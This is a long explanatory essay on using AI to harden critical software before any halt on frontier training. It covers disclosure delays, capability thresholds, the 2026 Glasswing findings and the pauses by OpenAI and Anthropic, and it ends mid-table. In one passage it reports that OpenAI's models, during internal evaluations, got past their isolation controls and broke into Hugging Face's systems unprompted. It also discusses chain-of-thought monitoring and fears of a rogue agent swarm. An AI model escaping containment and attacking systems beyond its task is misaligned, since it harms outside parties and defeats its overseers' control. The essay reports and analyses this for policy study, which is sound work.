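# Hardening Critical Software with AI before a Halt on Frontier Training: Order, Durability and Side Effects

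## What does it mean to harden software first and halt AI training afterwards?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make it do something its owner did not allow. The most capable AI models, called frontier models, can now find thousands of these flaws and, for many of them, write an exploit, which is a working method or program for using the flaw. One proposed response has two steps. Defenders would first run a hardening sprint, a concentrated, time-limited effort to use today's AI models to find and fix vulnerabilities in widely used software and in the systems behind power, water, hospitals and banks. Developers would then stop training more capable frontier models, because each generation is better at attack than the last.

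Hardening software and halting training are each weak alone. A halt alone leaves decades of old flaws within reach of existing models, and if training continues, defenders who harden their software still face a better attacker every few months. Doing both seems sensible, though a lot depends on how long it takes to fix a flaw and get the fix onto the last user's machine.

### The life of a vulnerability

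*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of a vulnerability in FFmpeg, a free library that nearly every large video service relies on. In 2003 a programmer added support for the H.264 video format. The decoder keeps a table of which "slice" of the picture each block belongs to, where 65,535 means "no slice yet", but the programmer didn't stop the slice counter from reaching 65,535 itself. The mistake was harmless until 2010, when a rewrite of the surrounding code turned it into a vulnerability. From then on, an attacker who built a frame with 65,536 slices could make the program write outside its own memory.

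In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find a flaw in FFmpeg that had been a latent vulnerability for sixteen years, meaning that it was present in software in use but defenders had not found it. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme that gives selected organisations the model for defensive work. The flaw was not severe, and Carlini and colleagues doubted that it would be easy to turn into a working exploit. FFmpeg's maintainers had patched it by the time of the announcement in April.

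Once someone finds a flaw, the steps that follow are much the same for most software. The standard description is *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. The finder reports the flaw to the vendor or to a coordinator. An analyst checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against others. The vendor develops and tests a remedy, usually a patch. The parties then tell the public about the flaw and the remedy, often through a CVE record, a public entry with a standard number. Last, the people who run the software install the fix. CERT/CC's table of roles gives tasks in this final phase only to these "deployers", so a finder cannot complete the process, even with a very fast model.

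Each phase can cause delays. Anthropic pays human specialists to confirm the most severe findings before it reports them, to avoid overwhelming volunteer maintainers with unchecked reports. As of 7 April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. After reporting a flaw, Anthropic may wait up to 90 days, plus another 45, before publishing the details.

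Discovering a software flaw helps both defenders and attackers. In Anthropic's tests, when Mythos Preview finds a flaw, it writes a bug report with steps to reproduce it and a proof-of-concept exploit. A maintainer can use the report to write and check a patch, while an attacker with the same report needs only to make the exploit reliable.

Writing working exploits used to be a separate and rarer skill. In March 2026 Anthropic described its Opus 4.6 model as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it got 181 working exploits. The company had not trained the model for this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the gain to general improvement in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which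 they say also made the model better at patching. If they are right, developers cannot get the useful progress without the offensive capability, and a halt aimed at that capability has to cover the training of general-purpose models.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers for a while, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. Mythos Preview can build exploits from such known but widely unpatched vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* notes more generally that knowledge of a vulnerability can favour adversaries when the people running the software cannot fix it. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term, but they expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They cite as precedent the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random input and watches for crashes, which worried people when it was new and is now a basic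 tool of defence.

### The plan as an argument

Stated as an argument, the plan rests on four premises, each of which has its own test.

1. AI models can now find vulnerabilities in bulk. The test is what the large hardening efforts of 2026 achieved, beginning with Project Glasswing, whose first announcement already counted thousands of high-severity finds.
2. Defenders can act before attackers have equal tools. The test is how much of what the models find vendors fix, and how much of that users install, in the time available.
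3. The fixes last. This has two tests: whether changes to the code bring in new vulnerabilities as fast as defenders remove old ones, and whether a stronger model would find what the sprint missed.
4. Developers can then halt training at an acceptable cost to defence. The answer depends partly on how much defenders would have gained from a stronger model, and partly on whether the halt needed to wait for the hardening in the first place.

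This order also depends on the sprint not speeding up the capability the halt is meant to stop. If defensive work funds the next model, or teaches developers how to build it, the sprint makes the halt more urgent and possibly harder to carry out.

The head start in the second premise is called the defender's window, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes it as "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, defenders have this advantage because they can give AI agents direct access to their own source code, and because they can use frontier models while attackers depend on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

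How long the window stays open is uncertain. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates from past trends that open-weight models lag the frontier by about eight months. Greg Brockman, writing for OpenAI in *The Defender's Window* in August 2026, thought the lag was only a few months. Under Anthropic's disclosure limit, a flaw reported to its maintainer on the day a frontier model appears could stay unpublished for four and a half months. With an eight-month lag, that leaves about three and a half months for everyone to install the fix before attackers have a comparable model. A four-month lag would leave no time. Some fixes take less than the full period, but many findings also wait in a queue before anyone reports them.

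Finding more vulnerabilities does not widen this margin. According to Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, the limits are now validation, maintainers' capacity and how fast organisations install patches. For the same reason, Ee and Kraprayoon argue that restricting access to a strong model only gives defenders more time. Vendors must test patches for conflicts, administrators must keep services running while they install them, and hospitals and water utilities often lack the staff to do either quickly.

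A halt also changes how long defenders keep their advantage in models, which is the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model. If only the frontier laboratories stop training, open-weight developers catch up within months and defenders lose that advantage, though they still benefit from seeing their own code. If everyone stops, the gap remains, but defenders never get a next model to find flaws that the current ones miss. In both cases, security depends more on the fixes already in place than it does in ordinary security work, where next year's tool can find a flaw that this year's misses.

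### What counts as too capable

A halt needs a trigger, and most AI companies have written theirs as capability thresholds, which are stated levels of AI ability at which the company commits to add safeguards or stop. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a group representing large AI developers, compares four kinds of threshold. Thresholds for computing power are the easiest to measure, but more computation does not always mean more danger. Risk thresholds address the danger directly, as a likelihood or severity of harm, but nobody can estimate those reliably yet. Outcome thresholds are defined by how much a model contributes to particular disasters. Capability thresholds fall between these and are the most common choice for cyber risk.

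The best-documented example is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Equipped with tools, it can find zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers can use before a fix exists) and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, across many hardened critical systems in the real world, with no human stepping in.
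- Given only a high-level goal, it can work out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it through from beginning to end.

Either condition is enough. The first is about the breadth of exploitation, and the second is about carrying out a whole operation, which might succeed through stolen passwords and misconfigured servers without any zero-day.

OpenAI has applied the definition to a real model, Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because Astra might have met those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second test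 from 20 recent ones in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. While working on that test, Astra discovered and used two zero-days. In assessments led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

This is strong evidence of ability. It is less clear how evidence from a browser and an operating system extends to "many" critical systems. The definition gives no number, so OpenAI relied on its own judgement. Jackson, Raman and colleagues objected to company thresholds on these grounds in January 2026, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They argued that many of these thresholds rest on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are only weakly connected to evidence of actual harm. They prefer quantities that show when a threshold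 is getting close.

Because the Critical threshold refers to "hardened" software, whether a model counts as Critical depends partly on the software it faces, so a successful sprint could in principle move a model back below the threshold without any change to the model. One of Meta's thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, covers automated exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-maintained software before defenders can find and patch them. Faster patching therefore directly affects whether a model crosses it.

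The halt in OpenAI's framework also differs from the one in the two-step plan. At the Critical level, the company commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Development can then continue, however many flaws remain in the world's software. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so this wording may change.

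### Halting training, limiting release, limiting use

People often use "pause" for three different measures. A training halt stops developers from making more capable models but leaves existing ones running. A limit on release keeps a finished model inside the company or among a few partners. Anthropic set such a limit in April 2026, when it decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available. A limit on use gives customers the model but blocks some requests or reserves some abilities for vetted users. For example, Anthropic has had three tiers of access for security professionals since October.

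OpenAI applied all three to Astra within a few weeks. It held back some training runs while smaller ones continued (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), delayed the model's release, and planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first.

Limits on release and use keep a model away from malicious customers, though not completely. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, and further filters back up the model's refusals. These limits do much less about a model that causes harm inside the laboratory. During internal evaluations in 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though OpenAI had not told them to target it. A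 limit on release would not have prevented this, because no release was involved. Limits on use fail completely once an open-weight model is published, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

A training halt prevents new models but does not restrict those that already exist when it begins. The plan therefore also needs limits on the use of existing models, at least until users have installed most of the fixes.

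### Three ways to end the sprint

A plan that says "first harden, then halt" has to say when "then" is, and there are three sorts of answer.

The simplest way to decide when hardening ends and the halt begins is to set a date, because everyone can see whether it has passed without measuring anything. But the right date is hard to choose. The think tank IFP has proposed $2.4 billion of direct funding over three years to secure open-source code and critical infrastructure. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* asks every business that uses software to harden its defences much sooner, ideally within a few months, and to follow this with permanent AI-enabled defence. Neither proposal ties the end of the work to a training halt, but the difference in timing would matter to anyone who did, because three years is more than four times the longer estimate of the defenders' head start.

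A second option is to keep hardening software until a model crosses a capability threshold, then stop training. This ties the halt to the danger that motivates it. But by then the dangerous model already exists, and confirming that it has crossed the threshold may take weeks. OpenAI took 25 days to get from its first warning about Astra to its conclusion. Under OpenAI's present definition, a model has already crossed the Critical threshold, so a sprint on these terms would have ended by 1 September 2026, less than five months after Project Glasswing began. Anyone who proposes this option now has to choose a higher threshold and explain why Critical was too low.

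The third is a hardening target. Defenders might agree to stop when users have installed fixes for every critical vulnerability found in a listed set of software, or when one more pass of the same model over the same code finds almost nothing new. This target is the closest to the sprint's purpose and the hardest to verify. OpenAI ran a sprint on its own systems with more than 250 people across more than 100 service areas, and its follow-up checks found that some fixes engineers had merged into the code were not running on its machines. If one company can lose track of fixes on its own servers, a target that covers a whole economy's software will need a great deal of inspection.

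The hardening may also never reach its target. OpenAI's sprint turned into a continuous operation, and on 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it was preparing another sprint. Continuous hardening is good security practice, but it is a problem for the two-step plan because developers can keep training until the hardening is finished. A planner could set a final date as well as a target, but would then have to accept a halt on that date even if some fixes were still missing.

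## Who has proposed hardening first, and which pauses have happened?

Many people have proposed using AI to harden critical software, and AI companies paused some of their training in 2026, but nobody has combined the two. The people with hardening programmes want AI development to continue, and the companies that paused spent the time on their own security and their own models' behaviour.

### Operation Patchlight

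IFP's proposal to spend $2.4 billion on open-source code and critical infrastructure comes from Miles Brundage's August 2025 essay *Operation Patchlight*. Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote it eight months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. He could already cite a researcher who had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a flaw in the Linux kernel, and the company XBOW, which had found many more flaws in open-source code through AI-driven testing.

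He calls the insecurity of open-source code a market failure. An attacker who exploits one library can make millions from a single ransomware attack, while thousands of users share the benefit of a fix and each can count on someone else to pay for it. By one estimate he cites, 70% of the code in commercial use derives from open-source libraries. Users are also slow to install fixes, and hospitals take 491 days on average to apply a critical security update to their equipment.

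Under Brundage's first pillar, "fix", the US government would persuade AI companies to give the maintainers of key open-source projects early use of each generation of frontier models, free or at low cost. In return, it could offer the companies faster approval of data-centre sites. Many projects have too few people to use this access, so Brundage would also pay non-profits to run models over the most important code, check the findings and patches by hand, and contact the maintainers. His budget for this was $100 million for the rest of 2025, $300 million for 2026 and $1 billion for 2027.

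The second pillar, "empower", is for the people who keep hospitals and power plants running, often alone or in small teams. Another $1 billion in grants would go to companies and non-profits that build AI tools for them. AI companies would add at least $1 billion worth of free or cheap AI use per year for five years. Brundage wants every administrator to have an always-on assistant that suggests changes to local software when a new patch conflicts with it. This money is for the last phase of disclosure, where the hospitals he describes lose sixteen months.

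Brundage doesn't discuss a training halt, and his scheme would fit badly with one. He expects both pillars to work better as models improve, and he describes gradual progress toward "cyberdefense dominance" that shuts out the least skilled attackers first. A halt in 2027 would leave the tools and the paid staff in place, but it would end the benefit of early access to each new generation of models.

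### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to Brundage's "fix" pillar, except that a company runs and funds it. Anthropic launched it with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to scan their own code and open-source code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and stage trial attacks on their own systems. Anthropic promised to publish what it had learned within 90 days.

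The company pledged up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants pay for the model. It also gave $4 million in cash: $2.5 million to two open-source security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Brundage had asked for $300 million for open-source security in 2026 alone. The credits pay for running the model, so they don't fund the slow steps, in which people check reports and maintainers review patches.

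Glasswing also has little that corresponds to Brundage's second pillar. Apart from the bank JPMorganChase, all the launch partners make or maintain technology. Starting with them is sensible because one fix in a widely used operating system protects everyone who installs it, but others still have to install the fixes.

Anthropic's announcement contains the best argument for the two-step plan that any of these programmes offers. Anthropic wrote that defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years, and that frontier capabilities would probably advance substantially within months. If defence is that much slower than attack, one response is to slow the models down, but Anthropic chose to start defending at once and urged the US and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology".

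Anthropic did not treat Mythos Preview as a last model. Its stated goal was to let all its users deploy models of that class safely, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. On 6 October 2026 it moved Glasswing's members into its wider programme for security professionals, which was by then offering Mythos 5.1 and includes new models as they appear. Glasswing's members therefore get successively stronger models for repeated sweeps, where a sweep is one pass of a given model over a body of code.

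CSIS's call for hardening within months doesn't end in a halt, because permanent defence is meant to follow, with no obvious point at which a halt would begin.

### A halt without the hardening

OpenAI comes closest to combining hardening and a halt in one programme. Its blueprint of 21 October 2026 lists three aims for governments and laboratories: building the foundations for democratic governance, empowering cyber defenders, and "pacing the frontier". The second aim includes equipping defenders to find and fix weaknesses before offensive capabilities become widely available, which is close to a hardening sprint. The third would combine joint action by the laboratories with government measures, so that safety keeps up with capability.

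But OpenAI does not make either aim wait for the other, and by pacing it means controlling the speed of development. Its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made this plainer on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They expect stronger defence against cyber threats to be one of the benefits.

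The people who want a halt mostly have aims other than securing software. Eli Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the US was serious, and the US would then push hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland worries about superintelligent AI that nobody knows how to align, or make reliably do what people intend. He thinks the solution is many years away, and he doesn't propose delaying the pause until software is patched.

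The two-step plan combines positions that different people hold. Brundage, Anthropic, OpenAI and Lifland do not argue for the whole sequence, though others may have. A supporter of the plan has to persuade Brundage, Anthropic and OpenAI that defenders can manage without a next model, and persuade people like Lifland that a halt should wait while vendors fix software. Both sides have reasons to refuse, since Brundage's tools improve with the models and, in Lifland's view, every month of hardening brings the systems he fears a month closer.

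### OpenAI's pause in August

In February 2026, before that year's pauses, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training even if its competitors did not. Any pause at Anthropic after that would be a new decision by its leaders rather than something the company had promised.

OpenAI paused first, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI stressed that Astra had no part in the break-in, which involved other models. But Astra could do more damage than those models if it misbehaved.

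On 7 August OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Other work could continue. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Monitoring would also cover Astra's chain of thought, its written-out reasoning, wherever it acted as an agent, including during training. If a monitor detected a high-risk action, it would alert security staff, who could interrupt the action.

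The pause then widened from one model to the company's training as a whole. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks, and put a larger run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in *Time* on 18 August, reported the pause and a shift of resources towards safety. Smaller runs continued throughout, so the headline's "slowing down" is more accurate than "pausing".

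On the same day, OpenAI said it was using the time to secure its research environments, extend the monitoring of its models' reasoning, and work on alignment. All of these directly address the Hugging Face break-in, because that attack started inside OpenAI, but they don't fix vulnerable software elsewhere, such as an unpatched scanner in a hospital.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In mid-September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known argument for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which did little damage but made him fear that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better behaved swarm of agents could take over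 the entire internet.

He was explicit that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law or other rules get in the way.
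3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying them could teach researchers little about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models. He believes that if a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, they could use it to reduce the risk greatly.

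Amodei's question about extra time is also worth asking about the two-step plan. Under that plan, defenders could spend the time installing fixes, which is more concrete than alignment research and easier to measure. Amodei would spend it almost entirely on alignment, with some time for public debate. He mentions software vulnerabilities as something a rogue swarm would exploit, but he does not propose using the extra time to remove them.

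Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing essays by technology executives, did not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but he objected to Amodei setting the pace. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei proposed to slow, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public on the promise of an enormous market. Even if Amodei is sincere, a company in front has the most to gain from rules that fix everyone's position. His plan does include evaluators and governments, but in September the only firm commitment was to the evaluators, whom Anthropic itself would invite.

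### The delay of 30 November

Anthropic delayed its own training eleven weeks later, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) specified that the delay was to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Readers could easily misread the headline of Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, as saying that customers would get the model in January.

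In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has separately stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Amodei said Anthropic delayed the training to secure the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That description is fair, because a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

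He still rejects a halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His legislative proposals do include something like a legal basis for a halt. Under a defined procedure, the government could block both a model's release and its training inside a company if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland supports that power but expects endless disputes over individual cases because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

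Some readers doubted that the delay was real. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposted the paragraph on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably bring out a whistleblower. Neither could settle the question, because only Anthropic knows when the run would otherwise have begun. Anthropic has since let in embedded evaluators, who might be able to find out. In September, Amodei had described such evaluators as the key to verifying promises of this kind.

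A commenter called RogerDearnaley gave the fullest defence in that discussion, pointing out that the delay was one of several costly steps. Constantin reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work. RogerDearnaley also explained why a company with Anthropic's views would slow down but refuse to stop alone. Its leaders might put the odds of a good outcome at 80% if they build the most powerful AI and 60% if a competitor does. They would then expect stopping alone to make things worse, while slowing everyone down might help. The figures are only an illustration, and leaders of every company may be tempted to give themselves the higher odds.

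### What six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project's model suggests that six weeks without pretraining delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues. When the run starts, it will presumably use six weeks' worth of better methods and so recover most of the lost time.

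In the same essay, Lifland is more positive about a different measure, a waiting period during which a company may not use a significantly stronger new model to improve later models. Amodei suggests a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will try 14 days voluntarily. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence.

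| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

For the longer period, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock attribute the modest results to researchers continuing to work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Even the best case in the table is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. All these numbers come from one forecasting model with wide uncertainty, so their rough size is more reliable than the exact days.

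The estimates concern the automation of research and do not measure cyber capability directly. The delay gives defenders six more weeks before Anthropic's next model appears, or longer if Anthropic extends it, but six weeks is less than half of Anthropic's 90-day disclosure period. The gain shrinks if another company reaches the same ability first, and the delay does not slow the open-weight developers who are catching up with existing models.

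Most critics of the delay think it is too small. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the strategy behind it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "race to the top", in which good safety practice at one company pushes the others to copy it. Mowshowitz replies that a company racing to superintelligence pushes the others to race too, and that even Anthropic's standard of safety is "still woefully inadequate". He agrees with much of Amodei's legislative programme, including not weakening companies' legal liability for harm, but doubts that careful operation by the leading company can make the whole enterprise safe.

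### Whose systems the pauses protected

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused to secure themselves. OpenAI held back work on Astra until the work met the company's new controls, and Anthropic held back its next run to improve the protection of its weights and the alignment of its models. The conditions they announced for resuming concerned their own laboratories. Neither company said training would wait until vendors had patched a certain share of the vulnerabilities its models had found, or until users had installed the patches.

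This still helps outsiders in two ways. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, attackers would have the model at once, and defenders would lose the months of lead they rely on. Better security for the weights therefore protects that lead, even though it fixes no software. A laboratory that contains its models well is also less likely to become the source of an attack, as OpenAI did in the case of Hugging Face.

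Under the two-step plan, defenders harden the world's software and developers then stop training. OpenAI reversed this order in August, when it stopped some training, hardened its laboratory and started again. Anthropic intends to do much the same in January. A pause of that kind could serve the plan only if the company changed the condition for resuming or spent the time differently. Lending the idle computing power to defenders for more sweeps would mostly lengthen the queue of unchecked findings. Staff who could confirm reports and write patches for volunteer maintainers would help more, but the hundred or so people Anthropic is moving are going to safety work on its own models.

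## What has AI-assisted hardening achieved so far?

Project Glasswing is the best-documented test of the plan's first premise, that AI models can find vulnerabilities in bulk. On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after its launch, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most partners found hundreds each, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

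Only the partners can check those counts, but outsiders did check some of Anthropic's own. The company also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real but agreed that only 62.4% were high or critical. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. Anthropic describes no equivalent check on the partners' 10,000, so that count may need a similar reduction.

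One of the confirmed flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and so host a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries would join the project. The new members include suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. The first group had few of these and consisted almost entirely of technology companies. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

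The totals then grew quickly. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams as Glasswing Finds 129,000 Flaws* (2026) reported that by early October Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, plus 5,500 from its open-source scanning up to October. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated high or critical. The figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That multiplier is a guess, since the partners who answered may have had the most to report.

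### What outsiders can see

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has kept a separate tally since April. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), dated 9 November, he could trace 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far in the year. He also doubts that the findings are as sound as Anthropic's figures suggest. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer open-source scanner were not vulnerabilities. It confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

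The curl result is a reason for caution about bulk reports, but it covers only one project. It also measures something different from the firms' 90.6%, because a security firm can confirm that a bug exists, while a maintainer decides whether it matters in the way people use the program.

The 442 records are a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of Garrity's tally, points out that outsiders can count only the flaws Anthropic reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, it never appears in Anthropic's public ledger. So there is a low count that anyone can verify and a very high one that rests on a company's survey of its partners.

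### Firms with the model and firms without it

A better test is to count every vulnerability published in the partners' products, whoever is credited with finding it, and compare the counts with those of firms that had no access. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) does this for 13 Glasswing firms, the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. It compares them with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch. No Chinese firm could join, because Anthropic bars companies controlled from China from using any of its models. The Chinese group includes Huawei, Lenovo and several router makers, which write much of their software in the same kinds of programming language as the Glasswing firms.

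Mosk uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in the Glasswing firms with the change in a comparison group. Disclosures might have risen after April anyway, so Mosk attributes to the model only the growth that the comparison group did not share. Published vulnerabilities in Chinese products rose 23%, from about 157 a month before the launch to 193 after it. The average Glasswing firm went from 29 a month to 116, about four times as many. If the Glasswing firms would otherwise have grown by 23% as well, that growth would explain only about 7 of their 87 additional vulnerabilities a month.

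Mosk's main estimate is more conservative than those raw totals because it weights every firm equally. Google's disclosures went from 70 vulnerabilities a month to 671 between June and September, and Microsoft's from 100 to 592, while the Linux Foundation's barely changed. With equal weights, disclosures by firms with access rose about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more per firm per month. When Mosk gives large publishers more weight, disclosures roughly triple.

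The extra flaws included serious ones. High-impact vulnerabilities, those scoring above the median for the damage they allow, rose about two and a half times, or by about 23 per firm per month. Flaws attackers could exploit over the network without an account roughly doubled. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as memory errors, which AI tools find easily because a crash confirms them.

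The firms were also not just clearing out old reports. A vendor reserves a CVE number when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, and publishes the record later. The median wait between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of disclosures that had waited more than three months did not change.

### How much of the rise is due to the model

The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have moved together without Glasswing. They followed the same trend in the months before the launch partners got access, and Mosk found no effect when he treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier. But Chinese firms are much smaller publishers, and since 2021 rules have required them to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricted what they can share abroad. Mosk found no sign that China tightened these rules in 2026, though he concedes that no public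 data would reveal flaws the authorities had withheld completely.

Chinese firms also had their own AI tools, so the estimate compares Mythos Preview with weaker models rather than with no AI. This comparison is more useful for the two-step plan, which depends on what a frontier model adds to the tools everyone else has.

Two of Mosk's checks give smaller effects. The first accounts for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February and which Chinese firms could not use either. When Mosk lets the Glasswing firms diverge from February, the effect he attributes to Mythos Preview falls from 120% to about 60%. This probably understates the effect, because the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March and the check attributes that month's growth to Opus 4.6.

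The second check replaces the Chinese firms with 26 large non-Chinese ones, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several banks. The increase is smaller, at about 40%, and the statistical evidence for it is weaker. The period is also much shorter, because Mosk has to stop in May, before some of these firms could have gained access in the June expansion. The effect measured against Chinese firms was of similar size in the first two months and grew afterwards, so the shorter period may explain most of the difference between the two estimates. The 40% estimate would be too low if some of the 26 firms had access from the start, which is possible because Anthropic did not name the 40 or more other organisations it gave access to at launch.

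The records of who found each flaw raise a harder question.

| Who found the flaw | Per Glasswing firm per month, before access | After access |
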